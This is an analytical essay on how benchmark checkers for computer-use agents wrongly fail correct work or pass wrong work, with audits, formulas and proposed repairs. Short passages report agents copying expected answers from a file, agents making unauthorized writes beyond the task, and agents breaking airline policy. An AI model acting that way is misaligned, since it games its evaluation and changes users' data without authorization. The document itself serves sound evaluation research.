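| All work on the original OSWorld | 4.9 | about 150 runs | about 590 runs |
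| The same, plus the 2025 repair at full time | 13.6 | about 410 runs | about 1,600 runs |

A training set or a benchmark that many laboratories use can reach even the highest of these figures, but a company that writes checkers for its own internal workflow and tries three agents on it probably can't.

The repairs continued after July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, found that the maintainers had since changed about another 10% of the task instructions, and that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the internet. It also points out that each correction makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, a problem that a count of hours doesn't capture. For example, if someone fixes an impossible task, the next model tested appears to have improved.

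Models can help find faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an auditing agent examined the 369 tasks of OSWorld-Verified for an average of $0.80 each, or about $295 in total. That cost covers only a list of suspected faults, which someone still has to confirm and repair.

### Spreading the cost over many tasks

AndroidWorld reuses code across its scripts, so each one takes less work to write. The code that Rawles and colleagues print for the text-message task is short because it relies mostly on shared functions, and the task that combines a note with a message can call the same check. Many of the database tasks only need to check whether a row has been added or deleted.

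Random parameters let one script grade every variant of a task, which spreads the work of writing it over more runs. Rawles and colleagues count millions of possible goals. This helps the break-even calculation because there are more runs and each one is more informative. Sixty runs with different values show how reliably an agent does a task, as sixty runs of one fixed task would, but they also show whether it can cope with a long name or a category hidden off the screen.

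However, the checker becomes harder to write. Rawles and colleagues say that writing a test that is valid for every combination of random values takes significantly more effort than generating the values. A thousand variants of "add an expense" still only test adding expenses, so covering a new kind of task means writing new code.

Much of this reuse was possible because the chosen apps all keep their data on the device and work without a login. The benchmark also fixes their versions, which reduces maintenance because an update can't change the layout of a database that a script depends on. Popular commercial apps often require a login and store data off the device.

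### Checkers written by machines

Wang and colleagues estimate that writing one training task by hand, with its environment and reward script, takes hours of expert effort. Their system generated 32,112 tasks, each taking about 45 minutes of machine time and costing about $0.32 in virtual machines. Lv and colleagues generated more than 24,000, at about one dollar and under four minutes per accepted task. At these prices, the obstacle is the scripts' error rate rather than labour.

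*UI-Mate* (2026), a report on training interface agents, gives a minimum test for a generated script R:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E\*) = 1

Here E₀ is the starting state and E\* is a finished state that the generator has produced. The test catches scripts that pass an agent for doing nothing and scripts that fail the reference solution. But it covers only two states, so a script that demands an exact copy of the reference file would pass the test and still reject every other correct file. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a second stage that checks whether the script tests for what the instruction requires or merely agrees with the reference.

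Wang and colleagues address the same weakness by splitting the work between two agents. They observe that when one agent both builds the finished state and writes the script, the script tends to re-check the steps used to build that state. In their method, one agent builds the starting and finished states, and another writes the script. The second agent sees the instruction and the two states, but not the code that produced them.

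Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, start from the application instead of the task. For each of 33 desktop programs, their system goes through these stages:

1. A coding agent lists the state that a program could read in the application, such as documents, preferences, history and plugins. It matches each item to the most reliable way in, which may be a debugging port, a database or a saved file.
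2. It writes small commands, called endpoints, that fetch or test one piece of that state and return the result in a fixed format. An application has 17.7 of them on average.
3. It tests the endpoints on the real application with cases that should pass and cases that should fail, and repairs them until they work.
4. A generator proposes tasks without looking at the endpoints, because otherwise it would tend to propose whatever is already easy to check. The system then matches each proposal to existing endpoints, adds an endpoint, or drops the task.
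5. A strong agent attempts some easy tasks, and a model judge and the script both grade the result. Where they disagree, the system works out which one was wrong and corrects the script if the fault lies there.

This produces 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each, or about twelve checks per endpoint. It saves work in the same way as AndroidWorld, except that a model does the programming.

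One repair was to a checker script for darktable, a photo editor. An agent had to import three pictures, tag them and give each a star rating. The model judge found all ten criteria satisfied, but the script marked four as failed, all of them about the tag. It looked for tag names in library.db, while the installed version of darktable keeps them in data.db. The system changed the queries and reran the script on the saved final state, and all ten criteria passed. Anyone who writes a checker by hand can make the same mistake, and an update to the program can break a script that used to be correct in the same way.

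Wei and colleagues ran this repair procedure on 450 easy tasks. The script and the judge disagreed on 159. The script was at fault in 76 of these, or about one in six of all the tasks, even though the scripts had already passed their tests. The system repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds, most of them in the first. It can't find a fault when the script and the judge make the same mistake, so the true number of faulty scripts may be higher.

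To measure accuracy, they had people grade 120 completed runs:

| | Repaired script | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the human on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Same verdict as the human on single checks | 97.3% | 92.2% |

Before the repairs, the scripts had agreed with the human graders on 85.2% of tasks. The judge was less accurate than the scripts, but it can still help improve them because the system uses its verdicts only to decide where to look for errors, and leaves a script unchanged when it decides that the script was right. The judge worked mainly from selected screenshots, which hide mistakes such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

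The 94% applies to tasks that the system had selected because they were checkable. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 generated tasks because code could not fully verify the results, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. Stage 4 had already dropped other tasks.

Writing a checker for somebody else's task is harder. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, asked coding agents to write checkers for existing benchmark tasks without showing them a solution or any attempt. They compared the verdicts with those of the official scripts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. With missing verdicts counted as wrong, their system reached 0.79 on customer-service dialogues but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where its checkers accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. None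 of these tasks runs through a graphical interface, but a checker for a user's request must likewise be written from someone else's instruction, without a prepared answer.

### When checking is easier than doing

Once a script is finished and can read the state it needs, checking a single run is far easier than doing the task. A person needs about two minutes for the median OSWorld task, and the agent that Rawles and colleagues built took 3.9 minutes on average for an AndroidWorld task. The script only has to look up what its author specified.

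For a task done only once, it makes no sense to spend two hours writing a script that checks two minutes of work, and a user would do better to look at the result. Generating a check on demand takes much less work, but the time and tokens it uses are not negligible. In one of the tests of *VeriCUA*, an automatically generated verifier took 60 seconds and 16,200 tokens per run, and VeriCUA itself took 97 seconds and 39,200 tokens. A person could do a short task in about the same time.

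A 100-second check adds little to a long task, such as one that takes 1.6 hours, the median in OSWorld 2.0, though such a task has many more results to check and more ways to be correct. A script that isn't worth writing for a single request, such as one expense claim, can be worth writing if the request recurs every month. In either case, the getter must still be able to reach the result. *VeriCUA* can reload the final state of an AndroidWorld run from a snapshot in about fifteen seconds and inspect it, which a user's own phone would not allow.

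## Correct work scored as failure

A checker script usually reads only the final state, so the route an agent takes shouldn't affect the score. But people who review failed runs by hand keep finding some in which the agent did what the user asked. This happens because whoever writes the comparator has to decide in advance which final states would satisfy the user. A run is a false failure if its final state satisfies the instruction but the comparator rejects it, and a false pass if the comparator accepts a final state that doesn't satisfy the instruction.

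### How a script comes to reject good work

Two ways of completing the same task often leave slightly different states. XLANG Lab describes an OSWorld task with the instruction "Change the first two paragraphs to double line spacing", in a document with an empty line between the two paragraphs. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also double-spaces the empty line, while an agent that formats them one at a time does not. Few users would notice the difference, but a script that compares the document with a single gold reference can accept only one result. The maintainers concluded that both should count as correct.

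Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, report a case in which a user asked an agent to change Chrome's language to Korean. The agent did this with shell commands instead of the browser's settings, and the script marked it as a failure. Scripts can also fail correct work on tasks that were meant to be impossible. OSWorld's annotators believed that VS Code couldn't change its background in the way one task asked, so they marked the task infeasible and the script rewarded only an agent that gave up. They had not thought of extensions, so an agent that made the change by installing one would have scored zero.

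Over-strict matching is a simpler fault. In another of Cui and colleagues' cases, the agent had to recognize a photo of Mount Hua, in China, and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepted only the names on a list, which included "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", a name for the same mountain that was not on the list. Adding it would fix the score for this run, but the next agent might write "Mt Hua.jpg". Spreadsheets offer many more chances for this kind of mismatch. XLANG Lab found scripts that rejected formulas that did the same calculation as the reference but were written differently.

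If the gold reference is wrong, every agent that gets the answer right fails. One OSWorld task asks for code that finds the median price in a table after replacing missing values with the average. The stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI redid the calculation and got 25.27. An agent that repeats the annotator's mistake would pass. Auditors may not count such a case as a false failure, since Dong and colleagues classify a task with an outdated reference as broken instead.

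Some scripts test for something the user never requested. Epoch AI's example is a car-hire task that asks the agent to show the cars available at Boston's Logan airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", sorted by number of seats. The script also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be 12 PM, which the instruction doesn't mention. In a similar case from Cui and colleagues, the user asks for a new column in a table that occupies columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, but the script checked only column C. They count this as a false failure, but it is a weaker example because many people would expect a new column to go next to the old ones.

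The column shows that reviewers can disagree about G. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some of the slides several boxes form one group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought the instruction fatally ambiguous, while the other made a guess that matched the script. An agent that moves the box scores zero, and whether that is a false failure depends on which reviewer judges the run. People completed 72% of the original benchmark, so Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. The true share could be higher, because people can also guess right on ambiguous tasks.

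Epoch AI concludes that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors. One reviewer inspected all 361 tasks in the version Epoch examined, which excludes eight that need Google Drive, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The 10% includes tasks with wrong references, scripts that are too strict or too lax, and instructions beyond repair, such as one about an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. Because the figure counts all these faulty tasks, it doesn't measure how many failed runs deserved to pass.

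### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues measured that share directly in July 2026. They took 60 runs with a score of zero from OSWorld-Verified (20 from each of three agents) and 98 from AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent runs with human labels. They used eight of these to calibrate their labelling rules and kept the other 150.

The runs come from five benchmarks. Besides OSWorld and WebArena, these are VisualWebArena, whose web tasks also depend on images; WorkArena, which sets office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web. The labelling went as follows:

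1. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently. Both had the same written rules and saw each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots.
2. Two groups of people labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.
3. Where the two human groups agreed, their label stood. A majority vote settled the rest of the 104.
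4. The other 46 runs kept the label that the two models shared.

Most of the 74 disagreements were about the cause of a failure. The models gave the same verdict, such as genuine failure or false failure, in 92.7% of the runs.

| Benchmark | What its check examines | Runs | Genuine failures | False failures | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 47 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
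| WebArena | Answer, address and page content | 23 | 18 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in ServiceNow | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference answer | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) | 15.3% |

Of the 150 FAIL verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one false failure, a WebArena agent had to find the single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a books forum. It listed all five correctly, but the script's answer matching rejected the list. In one broken task, an OSWorld agent had to work with the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The five broken AssistantBench tasks ran into dead search engines and bot checks, which are problems with the live web,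 not the comparator. Excluding AssistantBench, which checks no stored state, 16 of 127 FAIL verdicts (12.6%) were false.

The totals are more reliable than the figures for single benchmarks. Dong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% for the share of wrong verdicts. For false failures alone, the same method gives intervals of 7% to 25% for OSWorld, 10% to 42% for WebArena and 0% to 14% for WorkArena. WorkArena's false-failure rate could therefore be as high as OSWorld's, even though its sample contained no false failures.

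WorkArena could still plausibly do better because, when a task is to fill certain fields of a record with certain values, few final states satisfy the user and the script's author can list them. The author would have to foresee many more acceptable results if the task were to answer an open question on a forum or to format a document that could be improved in several ways. But 0 of 24 could also mean that the agents seldom finished these tasks, which would leave the scripts little correct work to wrongly reject.

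Reviewers also differed in how readily they overruled a script. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the scripts' verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. Agreement (Cohen's κ) was 0.59 between the two human groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. These runs are harder than average because Dong and colleagues deliberately included every run on which the models disagreed. Even so, the two human groups reached rather different error rates from the same screenshots.

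When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false failures instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An auditor who works from action logs alone will probably overstate a benchmark's accuracy.

### Other counts

Cui and colleagues reviewed a complete run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks that don't need Google Drive. The scripts passed the agent on 55.9% of them. Two researchers examined the roughly 159 failures. One found 37 that should have passed, and the other found 35. They agreed on 34, and the script's verdict stood for the rest. Those 34 are about 21% of the failures, above the 14.0% in the audit by Dong and colleagues but within that audit's interval.

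Both samples come from OSWorld-Verified, so the July 2025 repairs did not remove these false failures. Cui and colleagues had a reason to look hard for them, because the measured accuracy of the model judge they were presenting rises from 83.1% to 92.9% when human labels replace the scripts' verdicts. However, they kept the script's verdict whenever the two researchers disagreed, which tends to lower the number of false failures they report.

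Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran the model in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without written guidance on how to do the task. A reviewer could overturn a failure only with evidence from the site, the screenshots or the final answer. The agent's report that it had finished was not enough. They changed 47 failures to successes, between 9 and 14 per setting.

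Some of these were correct answers in a format the script didn't accept, and some were changes to the site that the script missed. Other cases are more debatable. In one run, the agent worked out a driving time of about 3 hours 24 minutes, then sent its final action in an invalid format several times before stopping properly. Gan and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the agent's way of stopping and the evaluation, but a user who needs the answer might reasonably blame the agent.

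False failures can distort comparisons as well as single scores. When Gan and colleagues raised the limit from 15 steps to 25, GPT-5.5's official score without the guidance fell from 49 tasks to 43. After human review, the scores were 58 and 57, so evaluator errors caused nearly all of the apparent drop. At 15 steps, the official score was 49 both with and without the guidance, but the corrected scores were 61 with it and 58 without it. Each task was run only once, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

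These results agree with an earlier finding from AgentRewardBench that, in Gan and colleagues' summary, rule-based evaluators can under-report success. The human labels behind that finding also contain errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench labelled as successes and judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. When human labellers are too lenient, their errors account for some of the gap between their success rate and the script's.

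A strict script also makes other judges look less accurate. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) tests a model that picks the best of several attempts at an OSWorld task. The scripts scored its choice as correct in 78.4% of 159 tasks. After people inspected the cases where the scripts disagreed with its choice, the figure rose to 92.8%. They inspected only those cases, so the review could only raise the figure.

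### Correcting a score

Let p be the reported success rate and f the share of failures that should have passed. Out of N runs, the script passes pN and fails (1 − p)N, and f(1 − p)N of those failures were correct work. If there are no false passes, the true success rate is

p + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.60 and f = 0.14, the corrected score is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.656, or 65.6%. OSWorld's interval for f, 7% to 25%, puts the corrected score between about 63% and 70%. If the scripts wrongly failed one agent's correct work more often than another's, that difference could easily account for a three-point gap between their reported scores.

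The simple formula assumes that no passes are false. If a share g of the passes is wrong, the first term shrinks to p(1 − g). Cui and colleagues checked all of the scripts' passes in their run and found no false ones, so the simple formula fits their data. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so g can't be estimated from their sample.

Broken tasks need a different correction. Nobody could have completed them, so those runs should drop out of the total instead of counting as successes. In the OSWorld sample, 2 of the 57 failures, or 3.5%, were broken tasks. At a reported score of 60%, they would make up 1.4% of all runs, and the score on the remaining tasks would be 0.656 / 0.986, or 66.5%.

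It is easy to confuse f with the false-negative rate, the usual measure of this kind of error. The false-negative rate is the share of correct runs that the script rejects, whereas f is the share of rejected runs that were correct. Both have the same numerator, the false failures, but they divide it by different totals. In terms of p and f,

false-negative rate = (1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

In the worked example, this is 0.056 / 0.656, or 8.5%, compared with an f of 14%. The table shows both measures, calculated from the published counts.

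| Runs | Reported success | Corrected success | f | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld-Verified | 55.9% | about 65% | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5, WebArena-Lite, 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% | 8% | 16% |
| The same with guidance | 29.7% | 37.0% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, WebArena-Lite, 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.6% | 11% | 25% |
| The same with guidance | 30.9% | 38.2% | 11% | 19% |

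The OSWorld scripts did worse than the WebArena ones on f but better on the false-negative rate. This is because f depends on the agent as well as the script. When an agent has few genuine failures, false failures make up a larger share of its failures.

Suppose that a script rejects 10% of correct runs, whichever agent produced them, and never passes a wrong one:

| True success rate | Reported success rate | f |
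|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |

An audit of the weakest agent's failures would find almost no errors by the script, yet the same script causes about two thirds of the strongest agent's recorded failures. A value of f from an audit of one agent therefore should not be applied to the score of a much better one. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld. An f of 14% would imply a true rate of 85.7%, but if the scripts instead rejected 14% of its correct work, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the true rate would be about 97%.

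Neither figure is a reliable estimate. The false-negative rate can also differ between agents, since one may prefer shell commands and another the menus that the script's author had in mind. The maintainers have also kept changing the tasks. Only a new review of the stronger agent's own failures would settle the question, and that review takes less work as agents improve because there are fewer failures to read.

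### Long tasks

Longer tasks give the script more chances to reject correct work because it has more results to compare. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have roughly 27 checkpoints on average. If each checkpoint had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, an agent that did everything right on a 27-checkpoint task would get full marks with probability 0.99²⁷, or about 76%. The binary score would wrongly fail about a quarter of such runs, while the partial score would lose only 1% of the points on average.

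A script's errors probably cluster more than independent errors would, because one misreading of a file can fail several checkpoints at once. Wei and colleagues' repaired scripts agreed with people on 94% of whole tasks. If the scripts' errors had been independent from check to check, they would have agreed on about 83%.

Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 give no partial credit. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a post from the data company Scale AI, examines two of them. In task 010, the agent has to read emails, pick out an approval letter from among decoys, and compile a checklist across ten files. The script makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, one of the best models scores 0 on this task and two weaker models score 1.

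The stronger model may have made a mistake that the weaker ones avoided, which would explain the reversal. The score can't show whether it did, because it would be 0 for both a wrong approval letter and a complete checklist that differed harmlessly from the reference.

Shi, Sharma and colleagues report that in task 018, an agent can successfully schedule a meeting by email and calendar and still score zero because it took a slightly different path, varied the formatting slightly or set a slightly different time. The first two resemble failures in OSWorld's shorter tasks. The time difference is harder to classify without knowing what the participants had agreed, because a meeting that starts ten minutes late on one person's calendar may be a real error. Scale AI builds training tasks and their graders, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing ones fall short. Two tasks out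 of 108 also can't establish a rate, but they do show that faults found in two-minute tasks recur in work that takes a person an hour or more.

### Repairs

There are two ways to close the gap between G and A. A maintainer can widen what the script accepts, or make the instruction more precise so that fewer results satisfy it. Many of XLANG Lab's repairs in 2025 widened A:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
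| One gold solution | Several, with full marks for matching any of them |
| Documents simply match or don't | A score between 0 and 1 for how closely they match |
| PDF images have to match in detail | A comparison that ignores minor visual differences |
| One exact color | A range of acceptable shades |
| Currency cells have to match in formatting | The script ignores differences such as a missing "$" |
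| An e-book's score is the product of its parts, so one zero wipes out the rest | The score is their average |

Accepting several gold solutions suits tasks with a few discrete outcomes. One OSWorld task asks the agent to join two CSV files (plain-text tables) without saying whether to keep the second file's header row, so either choice fits the instruction. The maintainers decided that the script had to accept every valid way of joining the files. A color or an image has too many acceptable results to list, so a tolerance works better, but someone has to choose how much a background's color can vary and still count as purple. If the tolerance is too wide, the script will pass wrong work.

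Rewording the task can be a safer way to avoid scoring errors, but it changes what the benchmark measures. XLANG Lab added phrases such as "using only built-in features", so that unforeseen solutions violate the instruction and the script is right to reject them. As with AndroidWorld's restrictions on wording, this makes the request less natural, since most people who want a picture edited don't care whether the program needed an extension.

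Repairs depend on somebody reporting the fault, but XLANG Lab says most people who find one have no motivation to report it. Some correct their own copy instead, or even modify tasks to get higher scores. Two laboratories reporting results on the same benchmark may therefore have used different scripts.

For WebArena, *WebArena Verified* reports a review of all 812 tasks. It repairs faulty checks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces the substring test, which is WebArena's must_include, with comparators that take account of the type of data. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for the released version, illustrates the method with a request for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023:

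1. The agent returns its answer in a fixed JSON structure, which states the kind of task, whether it succeeded, and the data it found.
2. The script converts each value to a standard form for its type. An answer that mixes "Jan", "Feb" and "March" becomes "january", "february" and "march", and the count 12 becomes 12.0.
3. It compares the converted answer with the expected one, item by item, and requires an exact match.
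4. It records the answer both before and after conversion, so that a person can see whether a rejection came from the agent's data or from the conversion.

Dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates get the same treatment. ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, a guide to the new checks, lists type-specific exact matching as the replacement for both substring matching and model-based grading. The script therefore needs no model and always gives the same answer the same verdict. For tasks that change a site, the new version checks what reached the server, partly from a record of the browser's network traffic.

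This removes arguments over format by making the format part of the task. An agent that finds all five monthly counts but reports them in an ordinary sentence would now fail, and so would one that gives the right data but labels it with the wrong task type. ServiceNow responds that current models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON. That is probably true of the leading models, but the requirement can still penalize an agent designed to answer people. Converting months or currencies to a standard format also wouldn't help an agent that solved the task in a way the reviewers hadn't thought of.

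*WebArena Verified* tests its changes on one baseline agent, where they reduce false negatives by approximately 11%. This could be a relative reduction, which would leave most of the false failures in place, or a drop of 11 percentage points, which would be similar in scale to the errors Gan and colleagues found, where scripts missed between 16% and 25% of correct runs. Either way, a result from one agent is weak evidence about agents that make different choices.

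Dong and colleagues recommend testing a comparator on both valid alternative solutions and wrong ones before release, and publishing its false-negative rate. Gan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks print the original and corrected scores side by side, along with the correction rules. Both proposals require people to read failed runs, work that scripts were meant to save. A benchmark could limit this reading to a random sample of each new agent's failures. If f, the share of scored failures that were actually correct, were near 14% in a sample of 100, its 95% interval would run from about 9% to 22%. For a reported score of 60%, that would leave the corrected score uncertain over a range of about five points.

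## Wrong work scored as success

A comparator tests only the properties its author wrote into it, so a final state can be wrong in other ways and still pass. In one OSWorld task, the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The sheet opens at 260%, and the script checks only that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI found that a single click on the zoom bar can take it as low as 10%, which is too small for reading or editing, and the script would still pass the run.

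A lower limit would fix this, but somebody has to decide how much counts as "a little bit". A limit of 150% would fail an agent that stopped at 140%, which many users would accept. A lax script also produces a false pass only when an agent makes an error that the script accepts, and few agents will choose 10%. The number of lax scripts in a benchmark is therefore not the same as the number of false passes.

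### Loose matching and doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could satisfy WebArena's must_include check by listing every possible answer. They also found that the language model that compares answers accepted an empty reply when the reference was "N/A". They estimate that such faults cause WebArena to overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

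Empty replies are a bigger problem when the correct outcome is that nothing changes. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer and edits a company's database. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the script checks that the database has stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues show that an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

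Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found a similar case in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. A customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected result was an unchanged database.

A checker script should at least reject the starting state and accept the finished one, but it can't do both here because the two states are identical. The script has to check something besides the database, such as whether the agent told the customer why the change was impossible. Running an agent that does nothing takes very little effort and shows how much of a score can be earned without any skill.

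### Changes outside the task

A script that looks only for the requested row can't detect changes to other rows. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares agents on business software, and its checks still pass an agent that creates the requested record twice or also edits a record the task never mentioned.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents do this in 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a goal and a separate list of the changes that the user has authorized. A program collects the set W of successful writes in a run and computes

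unauthorized writes = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

where A_explicit contains the changes the user asked for and A_implicit is a small allowance for bookkeeping. If the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, the reply is in A_explicit, but a comment on the linked internal ticket is not.

Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorized write. The 12.8% includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks that have no goal to meet, where any write before a clarifying question counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the rate is 4.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). The tasks contain deliberate traps, such as look-alike emails, so the rate in everyday work may be lower. Some users would also welcome the extra comment on the ticket.

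A script that checks only whether the goal was met can miss large differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

To catch side effects in general, a script has to check that everything else stayed the same. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this on replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar:

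1. The script copies every table before the agent starts and again after it stops.
2. It lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed.
3. It matches these differences with the changes that the task requires.
4. It fails the run if any difference is left over, unless that difference involves only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

If an agent cleared the whole week in AndroidWorld's calendar task, the run would fail even if the script's author hadn't foreseen that mistake, because the comparison would show four deletions and the task requires two.

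Whoever writes the checker has to foresee the harmless changes instead. If the ignore list omits a timestamp that the application updates automatically, every correct run fails. An agent might also move a meeting by deleting it and creating a new one, which leaves a deletion and an addition where the reference has one changed row.

Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected 25 failures in BFCL v4, a test of how well models call functions, and found that 20 were mismatches in the final state. Some of these mismatches came from real omissions, but others came from punctuation or from fields unrelated to the request. On τ²-bench, which also compares databases, they found eight false failures and three false passes in 112 runs.

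Their own benchmark checks each run for a list of required outcomes and fails it if any are missing. Over 420 runs, it produced 19 false failures and no false passes. With 346 passes, the true share of false passes could still be about 1%, or somewhat more because the runs cover only 70 different tasks.

Comparing the state before and after a task is harder on a desktop than in a database, because desktop programs keep writing logs, caches and lists of recent files while the agent works. Checking only a few neighbouring items, as AndroidWorld can do with its noise events, avoids most of these unrelated changes but misses damage elsewhere.

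Even a complete comparison can't detect a broken rule that leaves no trace. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline conversations in which GPT-5 earned full reward but a model judge flagged a violation. A closer review confirmed the violation in 30 of them. In some, the agent offered compensation the policy didn't allow or misstated the cancellation rules.

### One wrong number

Scale AI used coding models to generate 603 checkers for office tasks, and every one gave its reference answer full marks. Shi, Sharma and colleagues then took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed its corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks, and 13 took off between 0.4% and 10.7%.

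In the 25 cases, no check depended on the number in the right way. In the 13, the checker detected the error but averaged that result with all its others. If the number is one of 25 equally weighted items, a document with only that mistake scores 0.96.

These checkers were newly generated for Scale AI's own training tasks, so the result isn't an error rate for scripts that people wrote and reviewed, such as OSWorld's. But it does show that a perfect score on the reference answer is weak evidence that a checker will catch wrong work. None of the 38 checkers failed a document with a wrong headline figure, so the share of such checkers that would is probably below one in ten.

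The experiment is a form of mutation testing, a method from software engineering in which a tester plants a known fault and sees whether the tests catch it. It adds a third condition to the minimum test for a script R:

R(E′) = 0

where E′ is the finished state with one essential fact wrong. Zhang and colleagues build such near-misses by removing the last change to a database from a run, cutting a reference script short, or corrupting one output file. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) applies the method to the comparison of states itself, by damaging each database on purpose and confirming that the comparison detects the damage.

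A tester can also plant a fault in the checker itself. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well models write checkers, deletes a required check or makes a condition always true, then runs the altered checker on a set of example runs. If no verdict changes, the examples don't reveal that fault. The examples for its 222 tasks expose every planted fault, across 1,410 combinations of task and fault. Sometimes another check hides the fault by rejecting the same run, and the tester has to disable that check as well.

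In long tasks, a checker may only test whether the outputs agree with one another. If an agent misreads a receipt and enters the same wrong total in the spreadsheet, the email and the claim form, such a checker can pass the work. To prevent this, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) sets the values that each check depends on to those in the gold reference. Without this step and a final comparison with the reference, only 3 of its 417 candidates survived the mutation test.

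Mutation testing covers only the faults that someone thinks to plant, and agents make other mistakes too. Changing the zoom level to 10% would have exposed the lax OSWorld script, but its author would have had to imagine an agent zooming out too far. *VeriEvolve* (2026) instead ran generated checkers on files that agents had left behind and found three false passes and six false failures, as judged by an independent verifier.

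For errors that averaging hides, Shi, Sharma and colleagues recommend hard gates, which are pass-or-fail tests on the facts that matter most. With gates, the score becomes

score = g₁ · g₂ · … · g_k · (w₁c₁ + … + w_n c_n)

where each gate g is 0 or 1, c is the result on an ordinary item and w is its weight. The document that scored 0.96 now scores 0. However, a gate that is too strict also turns a small false failure into a total one. If five gates each wrongly reject a correct value 1% of the time, independently, about 5% of perfect documents score 0. Gates therefore suit facts with one clear value, such as a total, better than wording or layout.

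### Passing without doing the task

In another of Scale AI's tasks, the agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened a file containing the expected answers and copied them word for word. Any comparison with the reference would have passed the reports, because they were correct. But the score no longer measured whether the agent could do the analysis, and in real work there is no answer file.

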